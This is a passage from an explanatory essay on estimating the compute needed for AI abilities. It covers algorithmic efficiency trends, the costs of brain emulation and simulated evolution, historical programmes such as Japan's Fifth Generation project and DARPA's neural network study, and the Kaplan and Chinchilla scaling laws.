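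An estimate of the training compute needed for an ability is incomplete unless it also specifies how much compute the model may use per answer. The combination of training and per-answer compute that uses the least in total depends on how many answers people want.

### How quickly a requirement goes out of date

Suppose some ability needs 10³⁰ FLOP of training with 2026 methods. The table shows how much it would need with 2031 methods if progress continued at each estimated rate.

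| Source | What it measured | Fall per year | FLOP needed in 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet-level image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| Patel and Han | Easy language tests at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 2019–2025 | 1.9-fold | 4 × 10²⁸ |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Language models, extrapolated to 2023 scale | 2.1-fold | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| Ho and colleagues | Text prediction, to 2023 | 2.8-fold | 6 × 10²⁷ |
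| *From AGI to ASI* | A later estimate for modern models | 6-fold | 10²⁶ |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing models, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 10²⁴ to 10²¹ |

The top figure is over a hundred times Grok 4's training compute, while one H100 could perform 10²¹ FLOP in about a month. Most of that range exists because the estimates measure different things, and a rate for catching up with existing systems should not be applied to an ability that no system has yet. But even the estimates from 1.7- to 6-fold a year give requirements that differ by a factor of more than 500.

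Past rates may also be a poor guide to the next five years. Data could run short, and if spending on compute levels off, the gains that depend on scale would shrink. But AI could also speed up the search for better methods. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of advances in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. Patel and Han cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who says automated researchers could find many improvements in data just by training models on different datasets and comparing the results.

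In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) modelled whether AI research could keep accelerating through better software alone, with no additional chips or human researchers. It did so in 49 percent of his simulations. It never did in the fifth of simulations with the slowest progress in efficiency, but it did in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing how fast efficiency improves would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all his other inputs together. Leading developers could help narrow down this rate by publishing both the training FLOP and the loss of their models.

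## Can a cost estimate rule out an approach, such as brain emulation or simulated evolution?

A funder can safely reject an approach on cost only if its lowest credible cost is more than anybody will pay and will remain so for as long as the project would last. This is hard to establish because chips get cheaper and methods need less computing every year. Researchers have used biology to estimate the hardware needed to copy a brain, repeat evolution, or use the brain's own learning algorithm. The estimates run from about $2 million, which depends on an algorithm that nobody has found, to more than the world economy could produce in a billion years.

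### How much of the brain must an emulation copy?

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) set out a plan for emulation after a 2007 workshop in Oxford. An emulation would reproduce the internal workings of a scanned brain, whereas a simulation reproduces only outward behaviour. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would probably make one up, but an emulation would have the memory or report that it was missing.

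Brain emulation seemed to need no theory of intelligence, only a database of low-level facts about the brain and the local rules by which its state changes from moment to moment. Sandberg and Bostrom also thought that emulation had a well-defined goal, which people could perhaps reach by extrapolating current technology, while AI researchers had no clear measure of how far they were from success. But emulation's cost has not been predictable, which removes a good reason to prefer it.

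The 2008 estimates for a human brain, excluding the simulation of single molecules, range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s and from 5 × 10¹⁵ to about 10²⁸ bits of storage. Grace priced emulation at three levels of detail. The lowest requires 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or 1,000 H100 chips running at peak speed, which rent for about $2,740 an hour in total. The highest requires 10²⁵ FLOP/s, or 10 billion chips, which would rent for $27 billion an hour and draw about twice as much electricity as the world generates.

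Cost can rule out some versions of emulation. Simulations of individual atoms cover at most a few microseconds of activity, even on very powerful computers, while an ion channel in a neuron may take milliseconds or longer to open. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes this method as unrealistic for even a single neuron over a useful length of time. If a faithful copy needs atomic detail, that is a good reason to reject emulation for now. The cost of coarser emulations depends on which details matter, and only experiments on brains and models can show that.

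### Hardware for a fly, a mouse and a person

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the website for the 2025 report, gives figures for the mouse and human brains. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) converts them into numbers of chips. The fly's figures below come from multiplying its number of neurons by the typical needs of one digital neuron, which *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) gives as 1 to 100 kilobytes of memory and 1 to 10 million operations per second.

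| Brain | Neurons | FLOP/s | Memory | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 10¹¹ to 10¹² | 0.1 to 14 gigabytes | A gaming computer |
| Mouse | 70 million | 5 × 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ | 1 to 2 terabytes | About 20 AI chips |
| Human | 86 billion | 10¹⁹ | 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes | About 20,000 AI chips |

On H100 chips, emulating a mouse brain would cost about $55 an hour and emulating a human brain about $55,000 an hour. On the assumptions used earlier, the human emulation would need roughly a seventh as many chips as were used to train Grok 4, so several companies could supply the hardware today.

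The estimates are less settled than the table suggests. The full report's estimate for the mouse is only about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, 50 to 100 times lower than the website's. The estimates also depend on the software. A program that updates a synapse only when a spike arrives could need several orders of magnitude less computation than one that updates everything every 0.1 milliseconds, though the difference shrinks in dense networks where many neurons fire at once. Few of the tools for writing such programs exist yet.

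Memory and the links between chips limit brain emulation more than arithmetic does. Jianfeng Feng's team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simple neurons on 14,012 graphics chips. The model took about ten hours to reproduce five minutes of brain activity, mainly because the chips had to wait for each other's signals. It had about 600 synapses per neuron, which Schons considers five to ten times too few.

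A bigger problem is that the table may not describe an emulation at all. The scenarios behind the report's estimates range from very simple neurons to neurons with five compartments. They leave out the chemicals that adjust how neurons respond, as well as long-term changes in synapses, without which the resulting brain could not form new memories. Schons sets a stricter standard for a faithful emulation, requiring levels of detail for which the 2008 report gives 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP/s, a thousand to ten million times the human figure in the table.

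These are also only the costs of running a finished model. Researchers must first adjust its parameters until it matches recordings from real brains. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* says this could take a great deal of computing but gives no estimate, because the amount varies too much with the model and the data.

### The cost of the missing data

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies a lack of experimental data as the main barrier to better emulations, ahead of hardware and algorithms. The clearest case is the worm *C. elegans*, whose nervous system needs almost no computing power to emulate. The best recordings capture about half of its neurons while it is held still, and less than a third while it crawls, because its head swings nearly twice its own width every second. Researchers therefore don't know how to set an emulation's parameters.

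Schons estimates that a faithful emulation of an insect's brain would cost about $100 million. Half of that would go to wiring diagrams and a quarter to recordings of brain activity. Most of the rest would go to a virtual body, related experiments and a reserve for overruns. He lists the hardware cost as "Negligible". He gives no price for two items because he cannot guess them: how connections between neurons grow and disappear, and how chemical signals interact.

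The estimated cost of data for larger brains has fallen quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging all the wiring of a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million. Paying people to correct the computer's tracing of the neurons would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. Google has since released a tool that reduces the human work about 80-fold, and Schons now thinks the whole diagram could be produced for about $100 million. A funder who rejected the project in 2023 because of its cost would have relied on an estimate that soon became far too high.

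Even a perfect wiring diagram would leave out how strongly and how quickly each neuron responds. Researchers can record about a million neurons in a mouse, some 20 times per second. Recording a whole human brain well would require recording 86 billion neurons about 200 times per second, which may never be possible. The alternative is to learn from small samples how a neuron's structure determines its activity, then apply that rule to the whole brain. One study found that the size of a synapse predicts its strength, which supports this approach, but nobody has shown that it works for a whole brain. The database in the 2008 plan may therefore be impossible to fill by measurement alone.

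Schons guesses that the first convincing mouse emulation will cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and that a human one will cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. He says the costs could easily be ten times higher and the human date 20 to 50 years later. If a human emulation is run at a level of detail that needs 20,000 H100s, renting them for a year would cost about $480 million, a few percent of the human budget at most, so a funder would learn little about the total from even a perfect hardware estimate. If the brain needed a thousand times more computing, hardware would cost $480 billion a year, far more than everything else.

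### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

The Blue Brain Project began in 2005 with an IBM supercomputer and aimed to build a digital rodent brain. In 2009 its leader, Henry Markram, said that a model of a human brain was possible within ten years. The European Union's Human Brain Project began in 2013 with related goals and a budget of roughly €1 billion over a decade. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its narrow approach and its management. Neither project produced a working model of a whole rodent or human brain.

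Blue Brain's most important recent model covers 36 cubic millimetres of a rat's cortex and contains 4.2 million neurons, about 2 percent of the rat's total. Each neuron is very detailed, and the model tracks the supply of signalling chemicals at the synapses. But because the team began before large wiring diagrams existed, they connected digital neurons whose branches came close to each other, then removed connections until the density matched measurements. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that this makes the wiring realistic only in a statistical sense.

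The model's activity resembles activity in living animals, but many different parameter settings can produce similar activity, so the match does not show that the model's mechanism is right. Some of the tests were also a poor fit, because the team stimulated the model with signals from whiskers, though it represents a part of the cortex outside the main whisker area.

A cheaper project has come closer to explaining behaviour. In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, modelled a fruit fly's brain using simple neurons and the measured wiring of a real fly. When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread in patterns that matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. Most of the simulated brain was inactive, and the model could not learn or fly. A fly's brain is also much easier to map than a rat's. Still, a modern laptop can run a model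 of that size, and the wiring data contributed more than a supercomputer could have.

Schons credits Blue Brain with useful tools and data, and thinks that people who talk of failure overlook the progress made since. The two projects suggest that computing power is a poor first purchase when researchers lack the data to use it, but they do not show that emulation is impossible.

### Repeating evolution

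Cotra's evolution anchor is the product of three rounded numbers:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁰ animals alive at a time × 10⁵ FLOP/s per animal = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The figure per animal is low because most animals are tiny. At the estimated price per FLOP of Grok 4's training run, 10⁴¹ FLOP would cost about $2 × 10²³, or more than 1.5 billion years of the world's economic output. If the price of computing kept halving every 1.7 years, the cost would take about 64 years to fall to $1 trillion. Given these figures, repeating evolution animal by animal is not a sensible plan.

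Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, had reached the same verdict by counting neurons. They gave each of the world's 10¹⁹ insects a fruit fly's 10⁵ neurons, which makes 10²⁴, and multiplied by ten to include other animals. Simulating a neuron can take from about 1 FLOP/s, if the program treats groups of neurons together, to about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, if it models each neuron's branches in detail. They concluded that simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would take 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s, although multiplying their inputs gives 10³⁴ for the low end. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and a century of progress at the recent rate would have added only 15 orders of magnitude.

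Those figures are speeds, so they cannot be compared directly with Cotra's total. A year at 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s is 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP. Cotra's 10⁴¹ is near the bottom of this range because it works out to only about 1 FLOP/s for each neuron in Shulman and Bostrom's estimate.

Programmers could avoid much of evolution's work. Much of natural selection acted on things other than intelligence, such as the chemistry of cells and the ongoing contest between immune systems and parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. In a dangerous environment, it may favour animals that mature quickly over animals that learn well. Programmers could select for intelligence directly, with tests that gradually get harder, and a good test might take far less computing than simulating an animal's whole life.

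Shulman and Bostrom could not estimate how much this would save and wrote that it might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Saving 5 orders would reduce Cotra's figure to 10³⁶ FLOP, two billion times Grok 4's training compute. Saving 15 would reduce it to 10²⁶, less than Grok 4 used. Saving 25 would leave 10¹⁶ FLOP, which one H100 could perform in ten seconds. Researchers have run evolutionary searches much larger than 10¹⁶ FLOP without producing anything like a human mind, so nobody has yet found savings on that scale. But the range is so wide that the project could be either hopeless or affordable.

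*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a self-described draft by Ahuja and Schmidt, tries to put an upper limit on the figure using energy. It starts from the sunlight that reaches the Earth and converts energy into FLOP at the rate achieved by a human brain or body. The resulting limits are 6 × 10⁴⁰ and 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, slightly below Cotra's estimate. They deserve little weight, because the work is a draft and the conversion depends on the brain's computing speed, which is the quantity in dispute. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts, as in Carlsmith's median estimate, all the sunlight reaching the Earth in 10¹⁶ seconds would allow about 10⁴⁷ FLOP, so a limit near 10⁴⁰ has to leave out nearly all of that energy.

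Simulating evolution could also take more than 10⁴¹ FLOP, because a programmer would have to simulate the animals' environment as well. Simulating it in microscopic detail would take an infeasible amount of computation. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that this is necessary and expect an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning to work better than a copy of nature. That seems likely, but nobody knows how simple the environment can be. Ahuja and Schmidt originally set out to estimate how much computation it would take, but found it hard to make progress.

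### Was the Earth lucky?

Even a perfect count of evolution's computations might greatly underestimate the computation needed to evolve intelligence again. If intelligence evolves on only one in a million planets like the Earth, a programmer who repeated the process would need about a million attempts on average. At Cotra's figure of 10⁴¹ FLOP per attempt, that would take 10⁴⁷ FLOP.

The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth does not show how lucky the Earth was. Shulman and Bostrom compare a universe in which most planets with life produce human-level intelligence with one in which only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. In both, every intelligent species will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet. This is an observation selection effect, because planets where evolution did not produce intelligence have no one to observe the failure.

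How much this matters depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. Under the self-indication assumption, a person's own existence is evidence for theories that predict more observers, including theories in which intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this nearly settles how easily intelligence evolves before anyone looks at the biological evidence, which some people find objectionable. The biological evidence matters much more under the self-sampling assumption, which holds that people should reason as if they were chosen at random from all the observers who actually exist.

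Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop similar abilities, provides some of that evidence. Moravec used octopuses to argue that intelligence is easy to build. The selection effect explains why intelligence had to arise among our own ancestors, but not why octopuses became clever too. Their abilities are therefore evidence that evolution can reach at least that level without extraordinary luck. They are much weaker evidence about the later steps to human intelligence, which only one surviving species has taken.

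Shulman and Bostrom conclude that if we reject the self-indication assumption, the evidence is still compatible with intelligence being extremely hard to evolve. But the evidence rules out many particular explanations of why it would be so hard, so human evolution should still make people somewhat more confident that human-level AI is feasible. This conclusion about feasibility is reasonable. But because intelligence could still be extremely hard to evolve, Cotra's evolution figure is an upper limit on cost only if the Earth's success was fairly typical, which weakens Karnofsky's use of her report as a soft upper bound.

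### A childhood's worth of computing

A human child becomes intelligent with far less computation than evolution used. Steven Byrnes, a researcher on brain-like AI, considered what this would imply for cost in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021). He assumed that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm fundamentally different from today's neural networks, and that people could understand it and would eventually discover it. He said he did not exactly believe all this but wanted to see what followed.

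Byrnes started from the 10²⁴ FLOP that a brain performs by about age 30, but rejected the factor of 1,000 that Cotra had applied to it for her lifetime anchor, because he thought a brain-like algorithm should need about as little data as a brain. Cotra had also reasoned that human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, but Byrnes thought this counted the same inefficiency twice. By his rough figures, a computer performing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would draw 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times as much as a brain, so Carlsmith's conversion from neurons to chips already includes a large penalty.

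Byrnes expected the true requirement to be below 10²⁴ FLOP. A circuit of 30 neurons might only produce a steady rhythm, which a programmer could write as a sine function in one line. Running that line takes much less computation than simulating the neurons. He thought it plausible (a chance of more than 25 percent) that training would cost under $10 million. He also thought industrial-scale systems could follow within ten years of someone understanding the algorithm.

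At October 2026 rental prices, 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $2 million on chips running at 40 percent of their peak speed. That is one five-hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4. Judging by cost alone, a funder should abandon large neural networks and look for the brain's algorithm.

Byrnes's figure covers the computation needed to use the algorithm, but not to find it. Cotra estimates that evolution's search took 10⁴¹ FLOP, which is 10¹⁷ times as much, and a human search could take almost any amount in between. If researchers had to try 1,000 candidate algorithms for a full childhood each, the search would take 10²⁷ FLOP, twice Grok 4's training compute, and a million trials would take 10³⁰. A good theory of the brain might reduce the number of trials to a handful, but the computation in a childhood doesn't indicate how hard it is to find that theory.

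Cotra objects that companies would already have trained such a system if it were so cheap. Byrnes answers by conceding that nobody knows the algorithm. The answer is fair, but it makes the figure useless as a guide to funding. Many companies could have paid for 10²⁴ FLOP for several years, and none of them has produced a human-level mind with it. In 2021, a funder who refused to pay for more computation than a brain performs during childhood would have missed the approach behind today's leading systems.

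### Comparing two uncertain costs

Suppose a funder has to choose between approach A and approach B, and the estimate for B is 100 times higher. The gap is two orders of magnitude. Suppose also that the error in each estimate follows a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, and that the two errors are independent. The chance that A really is cheaper is:

Φ(gap ÷ (√2 × standard deviation of each error))

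Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the number in brackets. If each estimate has a standard deviation of 3 orders of magnitude, that number is 2 ÷ 4.24, or 0.47, and A is cheaper with a probability of about 68 percent. If the standard deviation is half an order of magnitude, the number is 2.83 and the probability is 99.8 percent. The levels of detail that the 2007 workshop considered plausible for emulation span seven orders of magnitude, so the larger error is more realistic.

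The comparison is more reliable when the two estimates share errors. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the 68 percent rises to 93 percent, even with a standard deviation of 3. Hardware estimates are therefore more useful for comparing two versions of one approach, such as two programs for emulating the same neurons, than for comparing emulation with a neural network.

An approach can also fail no matter how much anyone spends on it. Suppose A has a 30 percent chance of working and B a 60 percent chance, independently of each other and of the costs. The right choice is the approach that works or, if both work, the cheaper one.

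| Standard deviation of each estimate | Chance that A is cheaper | A is the right choice | B is the right choice | Neither works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 orders of magnitude | 68% | 24% | 48% | 28% |
| 1 order | 92% | 29% | 43% | 28% |
| 0.5 orders | 99.8% | 30% | 42% | 28% |

B remains the better bet even when the funder is almost certain that A is cheaper. A can be the right choice only if it works, so years spent on the cost estimates would raise its chance of being the right choice by only six percentage points. If A and B were equally likely to work, A would be the better bet in every row. The comparison covers only how often each choice is right, so a funder who could not afford B would have to decide differently.

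Comparing one approach with a fixed budget involves the same uncertainty. Suppose the budget allows 10²⁷ FLOP and the estimate for simulated evolution is 10⁴¹. With a standard deviation of 3 orders of magnitude, the chance that evolution fits the budget is about 1 in 650,000. With a standard deviation of 8, which better reflects Shulman and Bostrom's uncertainty about how much computation could be saved, the chance is 4 percent. That might justify a small grant to look for ways of evolving programs that need less computation, but not buying a supercomputer to run existing methods.

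## Have compute targets and scaling laws chosen research directions well?

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build computers for one approach to AI, logic programming, in which people write down facts and rules and the computer draws conclusions from them. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the cost at ¥54 billion, or about $417 million. *Aim of the Project*, written by ICOT, the institute that ran the project, says that logical inference from stored knowledge would be the central function of future computing, and the project's speed target depended on that premise.

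### Japan's Fifth Generation

In JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981), the planners set a target of 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second (LIPS) for their machine. One inference is a single step, such as concluding that Socrates is mortal because he is a man and all men are mortal. The planners estimated that a conventional computer needed 100 to 1,000 instructions for each inference, and that existing machines reached 10,000 to 100,000 LIPS. The target therefore meant 10¹⁰ to 10¹² instructions per second, and 1,000 to 100,000 times the inference speed of existing machines.

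They also set targets for what the computers should do. A translation system with a vocabulary of 100,000 words was to get 90 percent of its work right, leave the rest to human editors, and cost at most 30 percent as much as human translation. Another system was to answer questions in professional fields, using at least 10,000 rules of inference.

The project met the speed target. Nishikawa, Yokota and colleagues had designed its early single-user machine for 20,000 to 30,000 LIPS. The final parallel machines reached about 100 million LIPS, according to Tärnlund in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, or 150 million, according to *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project*, a 1993 evaluation by Feigenbaum and Howard Shrobe. ICOT's own description, *What is PIM?*, gives 250 million for a machine with 512 processors running "append", a very simple program that joins two lists.

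But the unit had changed, and Tärnlund conceded that the final LIPS "may not quite be the original LIPS". ICOT equated the 250 million steps with 3.6 billion ordinary instructions per second, or about 14 instructions per step, where the planners had assumed 100 to 1,000. Counted in instructions, the machine reached only about a third of the low end of the target. Some of the drop in instructions per step was real progress, because the engineers had built special instructions for logic programs into the processors. But the steps had also become less powerful. In Prolog, the language the planners started from, if one rule leads nowhere, the program goes back and tries another. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) recounts that the project gave up this built-in search when it combined logic programming with parallel computers and switched to another language, KL1. KL1's designers hoped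 to recover the search later but did not do so during the project.

Even in the original units, the speed would not have shown that logic programming was a good approach. LIPS measures how fast a machine makes logical inferences, so a high figure is useful only if intelligence consists mostly of making them. Search also gains little from speed. If every step offers ten choices, a machine 1,000 times faster can search only three steps further, and people still have to write the rules.

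The targets for translation and question answering would have been a much better test. Feigenbaum and Shrobe found that the project's applications remained demonstrations that nobody had put into regular use, and that the Japanese computer makers had become disenchanted. Machine translation eventually became cheap and widespread, but through statistical methods and later through trained neural networks.

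The specialists who came to Tokyo in June 1992 to evaluate the project judged it more favorably. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised programs that ran almost *n* times as fast on *n* processors, which nobody could have taken for granted in 1982. But many of the evaluators worked on logic programming themselves. One of them, Ehud Shapiro, described the workshop as "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the ministry's officials, to persuade them to keep paying. Shapiro (1992) concluded that the applications had shown the approach's practicality "but not its conclusive superiority".

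The custom hardware drew most of the criticism. *ICOT Evaluation Report* (Tick, 1992) reports that most foreign researchers named the lack of commercially competitive machines as the main failure. Bibel asked whether general-purpose parallel computers would have served as well or better. Ordinary workstations improved so fast that they soon overtook the project's machines. *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* (Watkins) reproduces a New York Times article from the time, which concluded that the project's path had seemed wise in 1982 but turned out to be at odds with the industry's direction.

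Shapiro thought ICOT's staff had developed the applications in an artificial setting, and he proposed grants of about ¥10 million a year for outside groups that needed such programs. Fifty grants would have cost ¥500 million a year, less than a tenth of the project's average annual spending. If the ministry had funded this work on ordinary computers in 1983, it could have learned whether users wanted logic programs before building machines to run them.

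### DARPA and the bee

In 1987 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, commissioned a study of neural networks, a field it had largely abandoned in the 1960s. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989) compared computers with animals by how many connections between neurons each could store and how many each could process per second. Processing a connection takes one multiplication and one addition, or two FLOP.

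| System | Connections stored | Connections per second |
|---|---|---|
| IBM PC/AT personal computer | 100,000 | 25,000 |
| Cray X-MP supercomputer | 2 million | 50 million |
| Connection Machine, with 64,000 processors | 64 million | 13 million |
| MX-1/16, an experimental machine | 50 million | 120 million |
| Fly | – | 1 billion |
| Hardware projected within five or six years | 10¹⁰ | 10¹² |
| Human | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁶ |

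The study's participants regarded the gap between existing computers and a bee as the field's great hardware problem. But the programs they examined needed little of the computing power they already had. Of 77 applications, only four were in regular use. All four ran on personal computers, and the most successful, which cleaned up long-distance telephone signals, had a single artificial neuron. Perhaps hardware was not the obstacle, or perhaps researchers attempted only what their computers could run. The comparison with a bee could not show which explanation was right.

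The physicist Richard Feynman asked a better question: what other techniques could do the same job, and how well did they work? The study's participants had some measurements that helped answer it. A network that classified spoken vowels made as many errors as the best conventional program. Another correctly distinguished undersea rocks from metal cylinders 90 percent of the time, which compared well with human operators. On this evidence, networks were about as good as other methods on small problems, and the study predicted that they would "find a niche" beside them. It also warned that nobody knew how training time would grow with network size, which was the information funders most needed.

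The study suggested spending more than $400 million over eight years, according to The Scientist's *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts*. Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that DARPA committed $33 million for 17 months and would then decide whether to continue. Given the evidence available in 1988, a small first payment was sensible, even though neural networks eventually proved useful far beyond a niche.

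### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then at Google, argues that a research idea can win because it suits the hardware and software of its day, even if other ideas are better. She says unsuitable chips delayed neural networks, which didn't beat other methods at recognising photographs until 2012. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had both backpropagation and the type of network that later succeeded at vision. But ordinary processors did a few operations at a time, while a network needs the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Graphics processors could do this, although manufacturers had designed them for video games.

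Networks did work on small problems before graphics processors. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained one on about 7,300 images to read handwritten digits, which took three days on a Sun workstation. When the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy repeated the experiment on a laptop in 2022, it took about 90 seconds. Banks used the network's successors to read cheques in the 1990s.

Larger problems were out of reach for any computer of the time. Training AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 2.5 × 10¹⁷ connections processed. At the rates in the DARPA study, this would have taken the Cray about 160 years and the experimental MX-1/16 about 66. The Cray could also have stored only a thirtieth of AlexNet's 60 million parameters. These machines were so slow that even a better-suited chip from the same period would not have been enough.

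The hardware that the study projected for about 1994 would have trained AlexNet in three days. AlexNet was trained 18 years later than that, on two graphics cards with a combined peak of about 3 × 10¹² FLOP/s, or 1.5 × 10¹² connections per second, which is close to the projection. The match looks like luck, since nothing about bees shows how much computing it takes to learn to label photographs. The 1.2 million labelled pictures AlexNet learned from did not exist in 1994 either.

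The luck with graphics processors may have brought the success of neural networks forward by about a decade. In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng trained networks on graphics processors up to 70 times as fast as on an ordinary two-core processor. If the price of computing halves every 18 months, a 70-fold gain equals about nine years of falling prices. Ordinary processors could do the work at a higher price. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to detect cats. A decade is a long time for a funder, but this evidence does not suggest that a different approach would have won on different chips.

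Supporters of general methods, including Sutton, can reply that faster computers help nearly everyone. The same decades of progress improved chess search, weather models and statistical methods that competed with neural networks. Chip designers also follow demand. Google, for example, began building its own chips for neural networks after the networks had proved useful. Hooker answers that a new chip costs tens of millions of dollars and takes years to develop, so a method that performs badly on existing chips may never attract the money for one that suits it. The Fifth Generation project shows the opposite risk, since its researchers got chips that suited their method and users still did not want the results.

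Counting operations instead of hours removes some of the bias toward methods that suit existing chips. The transformer's inventors wanted a network that could process all the words of a text in parallel, because older networks such as the LSTM had to process them one at a time, which left the chips partly idle. The transformer's advantage in hours therefore includes its fit to the hardware. But Gundlach and colleagues counted operations (FLOP), and the transformer still came out well ahead, so hardware fit doesn't explain all of its advantage. A developer who must train a model next month should compare dollars, but a funder choosing a direction for ten years should also compare operations, because chips can change in that time.

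### The 2020 scaling laws

The DARPA study had asked how training costs grow with the size of a network. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI answered this for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained many transformers of different sizes, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and fitted curves to the loss. The total computing in such a run is approximately:

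training FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, running the model takes two FLOP per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. These figures leave out some of the work of comparing tokens with each other, which is a small part of the total unless the texts are very long.

Kaplan's group found that the loss fell as a power of the computing used, with an exponent of about 0.05, so each tenfold increase in computing cut the loss by about 11 percent. They also calculated that a developer with 100 times as much computing should make the model about 29 times as large and train it on only 3.5 times as much text.

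This cost estimate directly shaped what people built. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Over the next two years, developers built models with as many as 530 billion parameters but still trained them on about 300 billion tokens.

### Gopher and Chinchilla

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind checked the rule in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. One of their three methods was to fit this formula:

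loss = E + A ÷ Nᵅ + B ÷ Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, since nobody can predict every next word. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is due to limited data. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

DeepMind researchers concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. With 100 times as much computing, a developer should train a model ten times as large on ten times as much text. DeepMind's model Gopher was therefore much too large for its data. The team then used about the same amount of computing to train Chinchilla, a model with a quarter of Gopher's parameters, on nearly five times as much text.

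| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| Training FLOP, by the formula | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Loss due to limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Loss due to limited data | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |
| Score on MMLU, a broad exam | 60% | 68% |

Chinchilla's smaller size raised its predicted loss by 0.03, while the extra text lowered it by almost 0.09. It did better than Gopher on nearly every test. It also needed only about a quarter as much compute to run, because that compute depends on the number of parameters.

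In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed the data from DeepMind's charts and found that the published formula fit the data poorly and was inconsistent with the results of DeepMind's other two methods. Their corrected fit still supports about 20 tokens per parameter, but it gives losses of about 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, roughly half the original gap. With a good balance between model size and training text, a developer could have matched Gopher's loss with about 30 percent of its computing according to the original fit, or 50 percent according to the corrected one, so the 2020 rule had wasted between 50 and 70 percent of Gopher's computing.

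Researchers disagreed about why the 2020 rule was wrong. Hoffmann's group blamed the schedule by which Kaplan's group had reduced the size of the adjustments during training, which did not suit the shorter runs. In 2024, Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song pointed out that Kaplan's group had left the parameters that represent individual words out of its count. These make up a large share of a small model but hardly any of a large one, so omitting them distorted the trend. Tomer Porian and colleagues, also in 2024, traced the error to uncounted computation in the last layer, an overlong warm-up period and poorly tuned settings for small models. Correcting these brought the results into line with DeepMind's, even without the change of schedule. Because the rule was extrapolated from small experiments, small errors in them had made its advice for large models badly wrong.

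### When the best-trained model is not the best buy

Chinchilla's 2022 rule gives the lowest loss for a training budget, but neither it nor the 2020 rule counted the cost of running the model afterward. Smaller models cost less to run, so many developers now train them on far more text than Chinchilla's rule recommends. In 2024 Meta trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter.

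A developer could match Chinchilla's loss with a model half the size by training it on more data. By the corrected fit, a model with 35 billion parameters needs about 3.6 trillion tokens, which raises training compute from 5.9 × 10²³ to 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The smaller model then uses 7 × 10¹⁰ fewer FLOP for every token it processes, so its total compute is lower after about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 5 billion answers of 500 tokens each. Chinchilla's rule therefore suits a research group that wants one model to study, but a company with hundreds of millions of users would use less compute overall with the smaller model.

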